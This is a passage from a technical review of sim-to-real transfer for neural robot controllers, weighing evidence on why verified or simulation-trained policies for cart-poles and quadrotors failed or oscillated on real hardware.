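The policy trained with noise settled within two seconds every time. The other two controllers took most of the run to settle in almost every case, and a settling time of 1,000 steps probably means the cart-pole was still moving when the run ended. Each entry seems to come from a single run, so the linear controller's one fast result is weak evidence.

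The quadrotor controllers had to fly through a series of waypoints. The group first tested all three in Gazebo, a robot simulator, using the manufacturer's detailed model of the quadrotor. Over three runs each, they performed about equally well. In real flights, the policy trained with noise flew the smoothest path with the smallest average error, both in still air and in the fan's wind. The policy trained without noise finished faster but strayed further from the path. The linear controller was slow in still air and failed with the fan on.

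The two neural policies succeeded in conditions their certificates did not cover, since neither had been trained or verified with a steady wind. The linear controller had the strongest kind of guarantee of the three, but for the crudest plant model. Curcio and colleagues blame model mismatch for its failure, which the fan then made worse. That is plausible, although they did not measure which part of the model was wrong.

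In the August paper, a verified neural policy also failed on hardware. The policies saved after the first stage of training had passed the check on the original small region, and the group compared them with the final ones. On the real cart-pole, the first-stage policy trained without noise did not stabilize the pole. The one trained with noise did, but less steadily than its final version. For the quadrotor, the group ran this comparison only in Gazebo, where neither first-stage policy completed the course. Curcio and colleagues conclude that zero-shot transfer requires a large verified region and that the region's size can be used to measure readiness before deployment.

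The runs only partly support that conclusion. The final policies had a larger region, but they had also trained for longer and on a wider range of starts, and either could explain why they did better. The October paper is a harder test of the claim because it compares policies of different designs.

### Small networks on a real quadrotor

Cao and colleagues wanted networks small enough for a cheap microcontroller. They tried five sizes, all with two hidden layers and between 2 and 32 neurons per layer. The smallest cart-pole network has 19 parameters. They trained each size in four ways and at two control rates, 50 and 100 commands per second.

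The four training methods used either the evolution strategy or reinforcement learning to train either a plain or a residual policy. In a plain policy, the network computes the whole command. A residual policy builds on a fixed linear controller, which came from the same kind of optimization as in the August paper. All four methods added some variation to the simulator, using random noise for the evolution strategy and domain randomization for reinforcement learning.

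The table gives the simulation results for the two evolution-strategy methods. Region growth is 0% if the verified region never grew beyond the starting ellipsoid and 100% if it reached the largest size the safety limits allow.

| Machine and control rate | Policy | Sizes verified | Mean worst-case return | Mean region growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor, 50 Hz | Plain | 3 of 5 | 320 | 81.6% |
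| Quadrotor, 50 Hz | Residual | 5 of 5 | 456 | 94.1% |
| Quadrotor, 100 Hz | Plain | 4 of 5 | 301 | 85.8% |
| Quadrotor, 100 Hz | Residual | 5 of 5 | 424 | 87.5% |
| Cart-pole, 50 Hz | Plain | 5 of 5 | 462 | 96.7% |
| Cart-pole, 50 Hz | Residual | 5 of 5 | 457 | 96.6% |
| Cart-pole, 100 Hz | Plain | 5 of 5 | 442 | 95.5% |
| Cart-pole, 100 Hz | Residual | 5 of 5 | 431 | 97.8% |

The plain and residual designs performed almost equally on the cart-pole. On the quadrotor, the residual design looked better on every measure, though its lead in region growth at 100 Hz is much smaller than the spread between networks. Its advantage came largely from the smallest networks. The plain policies that failed the check had 2 or 4 neurons per layer at 50 Hz and 2 at 100 Hz. In the residual design, a linear controller already keeps the simulated quadrotor in the air, so a tiny network only has to make corrections.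 The mean returns also seem to include the networks that failed the check, which would make the gap between the two designs look larger than it is among the networks that passed.

For each training method, the group tested on hardware the verified policy with the best combined score for worst-case return and region size. The cart-pole started 0.28 m from its target, the furthest the rig allows, and the quadrotor flew a waypoint course in the cage.

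| Training method | Cart-pole, 50 Hz | Cart-pole, 100 Hz | Quadrotor, 50 Hz | Quadrotor, 100 Hz |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evolution strategy, plain | Stabilized | Stabilized | Completed course | Completed course |
| Evolution strategy, residual | Slight oscillation | Sustained oscillation | Crashed | Crashed |
| Reinforcement learning, plain | None verified | Severe instability | None verified | None verified |
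| Reinforcement learning, residual | Persistent oscillation | Stronger oscillation | None verified | None verified |

The quadrotor crashes are strong evidence that the guarantee did not carry over to the real aircraft. If it had, and if the waypoint course were a typical scenario, each flight would have had at most a 1% chance of a violation, and two crashes in two flights would have had at most a 1 in 10,000 chance. The group deliberately chose demanding tests, so the course was not a random draw, but that can hardly explain such an unlikely result.

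The plain policy's two completed courses are weaker evidence of safety, because a policy that crashed on one flight in three would still complete both courses 44% of the time. Together with its clean cart-pole results, the two flights do show that a network with a few kilobytes of weights can fly a real quadrotor after training only in simulation.

The oscillations on the cart-pole may not have broken the guarantee. The safety limits allow the pole to tilt by up to 46 degrees, so the cart-pole can swing back and forth indefinitely without violating them. The guaranteed minimum return might rule out some of these oscillations, but the group checked the reinforcement learning policies only against the safety limits. Those policies also passed only on the original small region, and a start at 0.28 m may lie outside it.

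### Why did the residual policies fail?

Cao and colleagues blame the linear controller inside the residual policies. It is derived from an approximate model and cannot adapt, and the network learned to correct only the errors it makes in simulation. When the real machine differs from the model, the linear controller issues poor commands that the network has not learned to correct. Linear models have also caused errors in other learned controllers, including one for a pendulum.

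To support this, the group flew both policies in Gazebo with the manufacturer's model of the quadrotor. The residual policy outperformed the plain one there, as it had in the training simulator, so the ranking reversed only on the real aircraft. The group concludes that residual policies do better when the mismatch is small and worse when it is large.

The hardware results fit this explanation well. All six residual policies misbehaved on real machines, while four of the five plain policies worked. The fifth, a reinforcement-learning policy on the cart-pole, was severely unstable even though it contained no linear controller, so a poor baseline is not the only way to fail. The evolution strategy trained its plain and residual policies with the same noise, but the noise protected only the plain ones.

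The Gazebo test is less useful for diagnosis. It shows that the residual policy can fly in a second simulator, so a real effect missing from both simulators caused the crashes. It does not identify that effect, which could be aerodynamic forces or a falling battery voltage, both known problems in other quadrotor work. It also does not show that the linear part of the policy was the sensitive one.

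The August flights complicate the diagnosis further, because the linear controller alone flew the same type of quadrotor through a waypoint course in still air, slowly but without crashing. If the October policies contained the same linear controller, then it was good enough to stay in the air by itself, and adding a verified correction made it crash.

A toy example shows how that can happen. Suppose a machine has a position error x, and in the model the next error is x + u, where u is the command. The linear controller commands u = −0.5x, which halves the error at every step. Training then adds a correction of another −0.5x, because in the model this removes the whole error in one step. Now suppose commands reach the real machine one step late. Starting from an error of 1, the linear controller alone still settles, with errors of 1, 1, 0.5, 0, −0.25, −0.25, −0.125 and so on. With the correction,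 the errors cycle through 1, 1, 0, −1, −1, 0 forever.

A plain policy that commanded u = −x would oscillate in the same way, because the hardware responds only to the total command. The residual design is therefore at fault only if it leads training towards more aggressive total commands. That may have happened here, but nobody has compared the commands of residual and plain policies.

Delay is also only one possible cause. It would fit the stronger oscillation at 100 Hz, because a fixed delay of 20 ms lasts one control step at 50 Hz and two at 100 Hz. The network's computation time is too short to matter. The group measured at most 0.26 ms on a microcontroller slower than the quadrotor's own. Delays in the sensors and motors could be much longer, but the paper gives no measurements of them.

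The evidence on hardware is also limited. The group deployed one policy per training method at each control rate, chosen from five network sizes, and described the outcome of only a few runs. They did not remove or replace the linear controller in a residual policy on the real quadrotor. They could test their explanation directly by flying the linear controller alone on the same day, and then a residual policy built on a linear controller from a more accurate model.

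Work by other groups suggests that a fixed conventional controller does not have to be a liability. In *Agile Fall Recovery for Quadrotors with Bidirectional Thrust via Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a learned policy sends its commands to a conventional inner controller that uses incremental nonlinear dynamic inversion, which corrects commands using motion measured by the sensors. On the real quadrotor, this setup consistently outperformed the same policy setup with a simpler proportional controller, and it performed about as well as in simulation. The linear controller in the October policies has no comparable way to detect when the machine responds differently from the model.

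Plain policies, however, have transferred well before. In *RAPTOR* (2025), a single neural policy flew ten different real quadrotors, one with a flexible frame and some with mixed propellers. *RAPTOR* concludes that errors in the dynamics model don't really hamper transfer for policies that compute the whole command, partly because the main parameters are easy to measure. Some of the quadrotors oscillated slowly up and down, but only ones without an extended Kalman filter, a standard method for estimating position and speed from noisy sensors.

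### Region size as a predictor

The October results count against the August claim that the size of the verified region indicates how ready a policy is. On the quadrotor at 50 Hz, the residual policies had grown their regions by an average of 94% of the possible range, compared with 82% for the plain policies, yet the deployed residual policy crashed and the plain one finished the course. On the cart-pole at 100 Hz, the residual policies again had slightly larger regions, and the deployed one kept oscillating. These are averages over network sizes, so the deployed policies may have differed less. Still, region size made up half of the score used to select them, and it did not predict either failure.

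The two findings are compatible if region size is useful only for comparing policies of the same design. Training a policy further on a wider region probably makes it more tolerant, which would explain why the final August policies did better than the first-stage ones. But how large the region can grow depends on the simulator. A residual policy gets a larger region in simulation because its linear controller suits the simulated machine, and that advantage can disappear on a real one.

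## A pendulum controller trained on a model without damping

The Sapienza and Munich group compared controller designs, while *Control Synthesis with Reinforcement Learning* (Xu and Tran, 2025) compared plant models. At North Carolina State University, Xu and Tran trained the same kind of network with the same algorithm on a detailed and a simplified model of a laboratory cart-pole, then ran both policies on the real rig. Both had balanced the pole in simulation, though without a stated guarantee. On the rig, the policy from the simplified model dropped the pole, ran the cart off the track or shook.

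### What the simple model left out

The policy chooses a motor voltage between −10 and 10 V. Write v for the cart's speed, α for the pole's tilt from upright, ω for the rate of tilt and F for the motor's push on the cart. The cart's mass m_c is 0.94 kg, the pole's mass m_p is 0.23 kg, and l is the 0.33 m from the hinge to the middle of the pole. The detailed model, which Xu and Tran call the lab model, then amounts to:

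(m_c + m_p + J) × dv/dt = F − B_c v + m_p l (cos α × dω/dt − sin α × ω²)

(4/3) l × dω/dt = g sin α + cos α × dv/dt − B_p ω / (m_p l)

The simple model, which they call the linear model, is:

(m_c + m_p) × dv/dt = F + m_p l × dω/dt

l × dω/dt = g α + dv/dt

The simple model leaves out viscous damping, the resistance that grows in proportion to speed, at both the cart (B_c) and the hinge (B_p). It also leaves out J, the inertia of the spinning motor, which acts like an extra 0.13 kg on the cart. It has no factor of 4/3 because it treats the pole as a single weight at its midpoint, and no sines or cosines because it assumes small tilts.

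The simple model includes some drag, because a spinning motor resists its own motion. With the published constants, F in both models is about 1.72 newtons per volt minus 7.7 newtons for every metre per second of cart speed. Only the detailed model includes mechanical damping, which adds another 5.4 newtons per metre per second. The simple model therefore lacks about two fifths of the cart's total drag.

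The missing 4/3 also has a large effect. With the same constants, one volt applied with everything at rest accelerates the pole at 5.6 rad/s² in the simple model and 3.5 rad/s² in the detailed one. Most of that difference comes from the pole's inertia and the rest from the motor's.

### Training

Each simulated run started with the position, speed, tilt and tilt rate all within 0.08 of zero, in metres, radians and seconds. The policy earned one point for every 10 ms step in which the cart stayed within 0.2 m of the centre and the pole within 0.2 rad (11.5 degrees) of upright. Leaving either range ended the run.

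Training stopped when the policy balanced the pole for 20 seconds "95% of the time". This wording treats the 95% as a share of the 2,000 steps in one 20-second run, so the threshold should be 1,900 steps, but the paper gives it as 1,950. A later paper on the same rig, *Zero-shot Transfer of Reinforcement Learning Control Policies for the Swing-Up and Stabilization* (Xu and Tran, 2026), describes the rule as success in 95% of 5,000 simulated runs, which is a much more demanding test.

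Training used the same network layout, reward and algorithm for both models, but the optimizer's settings, such as the learning rate, were tuned separately for each. The comparison also relies on one trained policy per model.

### Ten runs on the rig

For each run, someone raised the pole slowly to upright with the cart standing near the centre of the track. Nobody disturbed the pole while the policy from the simple model was running.

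| Run | Policy trained on the simple model |
|---|---|
| 1 | The pole fell within 5 seconds |
| 2 | The cart ran off the track after about 4 seconds, and the pole never settled |
| 3 | The pole stayed up for more than 40 seconds while the cart shook rapidly |
| 4 | The same as run 3 |
| 5 | The pole looked balanced for 15 seconds, then the cart drifted further and further out and left the track after almost 30 seconds |

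Xu and Tran summarize this as three runs in which the controller failed to keep the pole upright and two with rapid oscillation. The first group is runs 1, 2 and 5, but the description fits only run 1 well. Runs 2 and 5 ended because the cart ran out of track.

The policy from the detailed model held the pole up in all five of its runs and recovered from gentle taps that tilted the pole by up to about 14 degrees, beyond the 11.5 degrees at which its training runs ended. It recovered more slowly from clockwise taps than from counterclockwise ones, although the equations are symmetrical. The researchers suspect the network never learned this symmetry.

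If the two policies were equally good, there would be only a 1 in 252 chance that all five bad runs came from the simple-model policy. So the difference between these two policies is real. It is less certain that the models caused it, because training again on either model could have produced a better or worse policy.

### The warning in the detailed simulator

An easy check is to run a policy in a more detailed simulator than the one it trained on. Xu and Tran did this with the simple-model policy, and it balanced the pole there too. They judged its paths in the two simulators to be more or less the same.

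The only difference was that the cart swung slightly wider in the detailed simulator and exceeded the 0.2 m limit. During training, exceeding this limit ended the run as a failure, so by the same rule the policy failed the check, even though the plot looked fine.

They also estimated how many starting states each policy could handle. A start counted as stable if the cart stayed within 0.2 m of the centre throughout a 40-second simulation and the pole stayed within 0.05 rad of upright during the last second.

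| Policy trained on | Simulated on | Stable starts out of 80,979 |
|---|---|---|
| Simple model | Simple model | 26,583 (33%) |
| Simple model | Detailed model | 16,318 (20%) |
| Detailed model | Detailed model | 46,178 (57%) |

In the detailed simulator, the policy trained on the simple model lost well over a third of its stable starting states. This drop is a clearer warning than the single plot, and measuring it required no hardware.

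The percentages depend on which starts the researchers sampled, however, so they are not success rates. The original sampling range included cart speeds of up to 10 m/s, at which a cart starting in the centre passes the limit in about two hundredths of a second whatever the policy does. After an initial 5,000 samples, the researchers sampled around starts that had already worked, then gradually farther out. The paper doesn't specify which policy's successes they searched around, so the sample may favour one of them. They also took few samples near the balanced state, which they assumed was stable. All the laboratory runs began there, and the simple-model policy failed from those starts on the real rig.

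### Was it the damping?

Xu and Tran mainly blame the missing cart damping, based on a sensitivity ranking. They calculated how much a small change in each of twelve parameters alters the detailed model's simulated motion under each of the two policies, and ranked the parameters by the size of the effect.

| Parameter | Rank under the simple-model policy | Rank under the detailed-model policy |
|---|---|---|
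| Gravity | 1 | 2 |
| Motor's back-voltage constant | 2 | 5 |
| Cart damping | 5 | 9 |
| Pole length | 6 | 1 |
| Motor inertia | 10 (tied) | 10 |
| Hinge damping | 12 | 11 |

Cart damping ranks highest of the three dropped parameters, and it matters more under the simple-model policy, which was trained without it. The back-voltage constant, which affects the detailed equations only through the motor's drag, also ranks higher under that policy. Both parameters that govern the cart's drag therefore support the diagnosis.

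Ranking the parameters without a controller would not have shown this. When Xu and Tran left the motor off, pole length and gravity dominated and the dropped parameters had little effect, so leaving them out looked reasonable. This is probably because a cart with its motor off barely moves while the pole starts to fall, whereas a balancing cart constantly moves back and forth against drag.

Feedback can reverse which models behave alike. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* works through an example from a textbook by Åström and Murray. System A follows dx/dt = −x + 100u. If u is held constant, x climbs to 100u over a few seconds. System B is the same with two added lags of 25 ms each, which barely affect such a slow response. System C follows dx/dt = x + 100u, so x grows without bound. If a controller sets u = r − x, where r is the target, system A becomes dx/dt = −101x + 100r and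 settles within a few hundredths of a second. System C becomes almost identical, with dx/dt = −99x + 100r. System B becomes unstable, because lags of 25 ms are long compared with a loop that reacts in 10 ms. System B is stable again with a fifth of the feedback strength, so how much an omitted effect matters depends on how strongly the controller reacts.

*Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (Lambert, Amos and colleagues, 2020) reports a related problem with models learned from data. The models that best predicted the next step did not always give the best control.

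The sensitivity ranking still can't settle the diagnosis because it covers only the detailed model's parameters. The 4/3 factor for the pole's inertia is not one of them, so the ranking doesn't include the omission that most changes the pole's response to the motor.

A bigger difficulty is that the simple-model policy kept the pole up in the detailed simulator, which includes the damping, the motor inertia and the 4/3 factor. If those effects at their modeled strength were enough to bring the pole down, it should have fallen there too. More probably, training on the simple model left the policy with little margin, and something absent from both models exceeded that margin. Xu and Tran note that they estimated the damping values from experiments, so the true values may differ. They also list signal noise, delays and the limits of digital control as possible causes of failed transfer.

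Dry friction is another possible cause, and neither model includes it. It is a roughly constant force that opposes motion and can make a cart stick. *Data-Efficient Model Learning for Control with Jacobian-Regularized Dynamic-Mode Decomposition* (2022) reports a cart-pole test in which a conventional controller based on a frictionless model could not stabilize the pole when the friction coefficient was above 0.1.

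*A Hybrid Approach for Reinforcement Learning Using Virtual Policy Gradient* (Bates, 2021) reports that a policy trained without friction balanced the real pendulum, but gives no run-by-run record. Bates worked at the same university, also under Tran, and used the same published rig constants. He also trained several dozen policies on the detailed model, and each behaved slightly differently. Some drifted, some swung widely and some jerked, and they tended to do the same on the rig. With that much variation between training runs, testing one policy per model gives only weak evidence that a particular term caused a failure.

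Cao, Theile and colleagues (2022), in *Cloud-Edge Training Architecture for Sim-to-Real Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained policies with five levels of simulated friction and then continued their training on a real cart-pole. The frictionless policy could not at first swing the pole up from hanging, because real friction slowed it down. Once it learned to do so, it needed little further training, which led the researchers to conclude that it could already balance. They explain that balancing is harder in a frictionless simulation, so the policy had practised on a harder task. The policies trained with too much friction had the opposite problem and needed more training to balance consistently.

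Training several policies on the detailed model with only the cart damping removed, and several more with only the 4/3 removed, would help distinguish between these explanations. The evidence so far is fairly good that the simplified model produced a worse policy, but only suggestive that damping was the reason.

### The swing-up policy that broke a wheel

The detailed model was not enough for the harder task of swinging the pole up from hanging. In their 2026 paper, Xu and Tran trained a separate policy for the swing-up, after which the balancing policy from the detailed model would take over. The swing-up policy succeeded in simulation, but on the rig it broke the cart's plastic wheel in less than two seconds.

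The recorded voltage went from −6.5 V to 9.1 V in 20 ms, and later from 8.3 V to −6.9 V just as fast. The cart slipped as it reversed, and the wheel broke. When the researchers added moderate random noise to the simulated measurements and commands, they saw the same violent switching. The noise diagnosis is better supported than the damping one because adding noise reproduced the fault. The researchers could have run this test before the wheel broke.

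To fix this, they added a filter that moves the motor voltage a thirtieth of the way towards the network's command every 10 ms. Even if the command jumps from −10 V to 10 V, the voltage changes by only 0.67 V in the next step. They also used domain randomization, and chose which parameters to vary by ranking how sensitive the cart-pole is to each one without a controller.

Only one of the policies trained this way worked on the rig, and its training had varied three motor constants by up to 5%. Policies trained with either four or all of the parameters varied by 10% failed, although several had brought the pole upright in all 100 simulated runs with moderate noise. One of them left the pole swinging for 200 seconds. Those simulated tests barely changed the plant, since even the harshest level, as printed, varied the parameters by 0.1%.

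The successful policy is weak evidence for choosing parameters by that ranking, because its training also differed from the others in how many parameters were varied and how far. On the real hardware, the policy typically took 15 to 40 seconds to get the pole up and balanced, compared with about two seconds to reach upright in simulation.

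## Racing quadrotors whose motors oscillated

Policies trained at Boston University between 2018 and 2020 to fly a racing quadrotor followed a pilot's commands more accurately in simulation than a conventional controller did. In the air, the best of them still followed the pilot well, but its motor commands oscillated hundreds of times a second. These changes were much faster than those of the swing-up policy that broke the cart-pole's wheel, which had learned to reverse its motor almost fully within 20 ms. The quadrotor's motors drew nearly three times as much current as under the conventional controller, and they overheated.

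The aircraft, NF1, weighs 432 g and measures 21 cm diagonally between motors. A pilot wearing video goggles flies it by commanding rotation rates in roll, pitch and yaw, and an attitude controller converts these into four motor commands between 0 and 1. Racing aircraft normally use a PID controller for this, a fixed rule that responds to the current error, its accumulated past and its rate of change. *Neuroflight* (Koch, Mancuso and Bestavros, 2019) describes firmware that replaces the PID controller with a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 neurons each. The network's inputs are the error in each rotation rate and its change since the last reading.

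### A reward that counted only tracking

The group's first simulator, released in 2018, pinned the simulated quadrotor at its centre so that it could rotate but not fly away. The reward depended only on the tracking error, the difference between the requested and the actual rotation rate. The trained policies outperformed a PID controller in this simulator, but the group did not fly them on a real quadrotor.

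Koch and colleagues compare these policies to an over-tuned PID controller, which reacts so strongly that it keeps correcting its own corrections. Such a reward does not penalize a motor command that flips between high and low as long as the aircraft rotates at the requested rate. On a real aircraft, each flip makes the electronics change the motor's speed abruptly, which requires a surge of current. The current heats the motor's windings, and enough heat destroys their insulation and short-circuits the motor.

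The learning algorithm explores by randomly varying the network's outputs, and the simulator clips any output that falls outside the permitted range. In his doctoral thesis, *Flight Controller Synthesis via Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Koch (2019) reports that this clipping also contributed significantly to the oscillation. This is probably because, when the limit is 1, an output of 1.4 has the same effect as an output of 1, so training does little to bring the output back into range.

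Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020), in *Regularizing Action Policies for Smooth Control with Reinforcement Learning*, found the same tendency in a problem with no physics or noise. The policy had to make a number follow a target, and each command moved the number by that amount, so the best command always equaled the current error. Standard algorithms instead learned something close to a switch, with a large push one way or the other depending on the sign of the error, and the number oscillated around its target. A policy can therefore learn to oscillate without any sim-to-real gap.

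### From the first flights to overheated motors

For the first flights, the group added two terms to the reward, one favouring small changes in the motor commands when the tracking error was already small and the other favouring low commands overall. With the new training setup, the commands changed 88% less from step to step in simulation.

The simulated aircraft was still a poor match for NF1, since it was a stock model of a camera quadrotor three times as heavy, with adjusted motors. The group also had to train without gravity, because otherwise the real quadrotor would not stay on the ground at idle. Even so, the network flew NF1 stably through rolls, flips and dives in five test flights. Its average tracking error was 16 degrees per second, compared with 3 when Koch replayed the pilot's commands in the simulator. Gusts above 30 mph account for some of the difference in at least one flight.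 Koch saw no harmful oscillation or heat in the motors.

He then built a much better model of NF1, with the real frame's geometry and motor behaviour measured on a test stand. Training on this model greatly reduced the tracking error in flight. But the flight logs now showed strong oscillation in the motor commands, which Koch says did not affect the aircraft's stability.

The oscillation affected the motors. In *How to Train your Quadrotor*, Mysore, Mabsout and colleagues (2020) used the best policy from this work as their baseline and had to limit its test flights because the motors overheated. They write that it was the only controllable policy among dozens trained in simulation, although the same group's other 2020 paper refers to "a handful". There is no record of a motor burning out.

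In these flights the baseline tracked about as well as a tuned PID controller, with an average error of 5.19 degrees per second against 5.01, but it drew an average of 22.87 A against 8.07 A. Its commands oscillated most strongly at about 330 Hz. The group's newer networks issued 730 commands a second, and at that rate a command that reversed at every step would oscillate at 365 Hz. If the baseline ran at the same rate, its commands were reversing at nearly every step.

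### A strong reaction and a slow motor

Motor lag, the time a motor takes to reach its commanded speed, can make a policy that works in simulation oscillate on hardware. Suppose the error in the rotation rate is x, and the policy always commands a push of −x. If the motor delivers the push instantly, any error disappears in one step.

If the motor is slower and closes only a tenth of the gap to its command at each step, an error of 1 becomes 0.9, 0.72, 0.49, 0.23 and −0.03. The error is then almost zero, but the motor has built up a push of −0.26 and needs time to reverse. The aircraft overshoots to an error of −0.60, then swings back to +0.36, and each later swing is also about 40% smaller than the last. If the readings also reach the policy one step late, the swings never shrink, and they grow if the policy reacts any more strongly.

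A policy that reacts a tenth as strongly overshoots by only 15%. But it first reaches the target after 24 steps instead of 5.

This kind of oscillation is slow, because the motor needs many steps to reverse. In the example a full cycle takes 20 steps, or about 37 Hz at 730 commands a second. Motor lag alone is therefore an unlikely source of a 330 Hz oscillation, and sensor noise is a more likely one. The gyroscope's reading jitters from one step to the next, and a policy that reacts strongly passes the jitter on to the motors. The motors can't follow such fast changes, so the aircraft's rotation barely responds, but they still draw the extra current. This would explain how the baseline policy could track as well as the PID controller while using nearly three times the current. Vibration from the motors could add to the noise.

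Koch's experience supports the noise explanation. When he added random noise to the simulated gyroscope during training, the real motors oscillated less.

### Was the simulator to blame?

Koch notes that most quadrotor research assumes motors respond instantly, but his own simulators included motor lag. The first version gave each rotor a small controller that brought it up to speed gradually, and the later one used the motor response he had measured on the test stand. The policy that overheated the motors apparently came from the later version, so missing motor lag can hardly be the main explanation, though the modeled lag may have been wrong in detail.

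Mysore and colleagues instead hypothesize that the reward was to blame. By then, Koch's reward was a sum of five terms on very different scales. A policy lost 50 points when a motor command jumped by half its range, but it could earn up to 1,000 points at every step with a small tracking error by keeping the commands low on average. It could therefore make up for the penalty on a rough command with gains from other terms.

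To check the simulator, the group replayed the motor commands from 160 half-second stretches of recorded flight in simulation, starting each from the same state as the real flight. After 3 ms, about two control steps, the simulated and real rotation rates differed by about 3 degrees per second, and the difference grew large over longer periods. They argue that accuracy over two steps is enough for a policy. That is doubtful, because oscillation builds up over many steps. The toy loop above takes 20 steps to complete one cycle, so a simulator could be accurate over two steps and still be wrong about whether the loop settles. The group also ran a more relevant test, replaying pilot inputs through the whole simulated loop, and the simulated and real rates differed by 6.5 degrees per second on average. But they used one of their new, smooth policies for this test rather than the one that oscillated.

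The best evidence about the simulator is in the other 2020 paper, which scores how rough each controller's commands are. The score averages the frequencies in the command signal, weighted by their strength, so fast, strong oscillation scores high. In flight, the baseline policy scored 4.3 and the PID controller 0.4. In simulation, they scored 3.23 and 0.29. The baseline's score was about eleven times the PID controller's in both.

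So most of the oscillation was already present in simulation, even though the companion paper describes the baseline's simulated control as smooth. The oscillation had no consequences there because the simulator didn't model the motor windings heating up, and the simulated results include no current measurements. Anyone who had compared the two controllers' commands before the first flight would have seen a warning.

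Modeling the delay did matter for a fixed-wing drone. Bøhn, Coates and colleagues (2021), in *Data-Efficient Deep Reinforcement Learning for Attitude Control of Fixed-Wing UAVs*, found that training with a significant actuation delay and varied simulated dynamics was crucial for transfer to the real aircraft. Their policy performed about as well as the drone's standard PID controller.

### Penalizing rough commands

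The two 2020 papers offer different remedies. The first, called CAPS (Conditioning for Action Policy Smoothness), subtracts two penalties from the quantity that training maximizes:

J_CAPS = J − λ_T ‖π(s_t) − π(s_{t+1})‖ − λ_S ‖π(s_t) − π(s̄_t)‖

J is the usual training objective and π(s) is the policy's command in state s. The temporal penalty is the difference between the commands at two successive steps. The spatial penalty is the difference between the commands for the state s_t and for a nearby state s̄_t, which the program gets by adding a little random noise to s_t. The weights λ_T and λ_S set the strength of each penalty.

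The spatial penalty increases with how strongly a policy reacts to small changes in state. If a policy commands −kx, a disturbance of 0.1 in x changes the command by 0.1k, so doubling k doubles the penalty. The spatial penalty should help with sensor noise, while the temporal penalty discourages rapid switching whatever its cause.

The second remedy is RE+AL, a training framework with a redesigned reward. The reward is the geometric mean (the cube root of the product) of three scores between 0 and 1, for accurate tracking, small command changes, and motor use close to the 34% that the real aircraft needs to hover. This keeps good tracking from easily making up for rough commands. For example, scores of 1, 1 and 0.1 have an ordinary average of 0.7 but a geometric mean of only 0.46. RE+AL also gives the network its previous command as an input and trains it on targets that vary continuously,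 as a pilot's do, instead of jumping between fixed values.

The table gives average tracking errors in degrees per second. "Temporal only" and "spatial only" are versions of CAPS with only one of its two penalties.

| Controller | Error, simulation | Error, flight | Roughness, simulation | Roughness, flight | Current, flight |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PID | 11.41 | 5.01 | 0.29 | 0.40 | 8.07 A |
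| Neuroflight baseline | 7.30 | 5.19 | 3.23 | 4.30 | 22.87 A |
| Temporal only | 11.36 | 7.82 | 0.056 | 1.10 | 7.59 A |
| Spatial only | 16.66 | 14.85 | 0.021 | 0.37 | 4.59 A |
| CAPS, both penalties | 9.26 | 9.28 | 0.021 | 0.16 | 4.86 A |
| RE+AL | 6.75 | 4.20 | not given | not given | 5.86 A |

Both papers report the same figures for the PID controller and the baseline, so those figures come from one set of measurements. The baseline figures are for a single policy, while those for CAPS and its variants are averages over ten separately trained policies.

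CAPS cut the current by 79% compared with the baseline, but its tracking error in flight was 79% higher, which Mysore and colleagues considered acceptable for real flight. The spatial penalty alone nearly tripled the tracking error, though it also gave the lowest current. With only the temporal penalty, the policies tracked better but were about twenty times as rough on the real aircraft as in simulation, which is consistent with their passing on sensor noise.

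RE+AL seems to avoid this drawback. Its policies tracked slightly better than the PID controller and drew less current, and all of them could fly. Their strongest oscillation was at about 130 Hz and much weaker than the baseline's. However, some applied too much control effort in yaw, and a large yaw request could jolt the aircraft in roll or pitch, although the pilot recovered quickly. Preliminary tests also suggested that longer training made the real motor commands noisier, which the group attributes to overfitting to the simulator. Since RE+AL changed the reward, the network's inputs, the training targets and the network's size all at once, it is unclear which change removed most of the oscillation.

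Engineers usually smooth a noisy command with a filter, as Xu and Tran did for their cart-pole. Mysore and colleagues tried this on the simple tracking problem by adding filters to a policy trained without them. Some filters caused slight overshoot, and one made the policy lose control completely, because a filter delays the command and the policy had not learned to allow for the delay. Training with the filter worked on simple tasks but not on the quadrotor.

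### After 2020

*Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for the Low-Level Control of a Quadrotor UAV* (2023) still lists high-frequency oscillation as a key challenge, since hardware cannot carry out rapidly oscillating commands and may fail. It uses both CAPS penalties, but these limit how fast a command changes and not how large it is, so it adds a third that discourages commands far from a nominal value, such as the thrust each rotor needs to hover.

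Some of the cart-pole policies that Cao and colleagues tested in 2026 also oscillated on hardware, though there it was the cart that kept swinging. It is less clear whether the newest quadrotor policies still overheat their motors, because the comparison of motor currents dates from 2020. That comparison should be easier to repeat now, because *A Neural Network Mode for PX4 on Embedded Flight Controllers* (2025) provides open-source code for running neural controllers inside PX4, a widely used autopilot, on off-the-shelf flight hardware.

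## Quadrotors, aerodynamic forces and battery voltage

Simulators often simplify a quadrotor's aerodynamics and battery. Hwangbo, Sa and colleagues (2017) did this deliberately in *Control of a Quadrotor with Reinforcement Learning* to show what a very simple model could achieve. They modelled the quadrotor as a rigid body with four thrust forces and no drag. They added the network's output to that of a simple conventional controller, making the network a residual policy like the ones that crashed a quadrotor in 2026. In 100 simulated runs from random states, many of them far from upright, the quadrotor touched the ground in 4% of runs under the learned policy and 71% under a conventional controller that plans ahead with a linear model.

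The policy then flew a real 0.67 kg quadrotor with no further training. It followed waypoints with a small error, and the researchers listed the differences they had noticed between the simulator and the aircraft:

- The motors sped up fairly quickly but slowed down quite slowly, and nobody knew how their built-in controllers regulated speed.
- The air behaved differently near the floor.
- The battery level kept changing, and so did the weight distribution, mostly when someone swapped the battery. The rotor speed needed to hover changed with them.
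- Wireless delay and errors in the estimated position also affected the flights.

In another test, the researchers threw the quadrotor by hand at about 5 m/s, nearly upside down, and switched the policy on as it began to fall. They also ran the same policy on a simulated quadrotor, starting from the recorded launch state. The real quadrotor was steadier than the simulated one. They believe that air drag and a gyroscopic effect, both missing from the simulation model, damped its motion. This explanation is plausible but unconfirmed, because they did not test either effect separately.

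Omitting a physical effect can make the simulated task harder than the real one, as it did for the cart-pole policies trained without friction. Drag, for example, helps a quadrotor stop tumbling. But when a quadrotor has to sustain a high speed, its motors must overcome drag and can produce less thrust as the battery drains, so omitting these effects makes the simulated task easier.

### How a battery limits thrust

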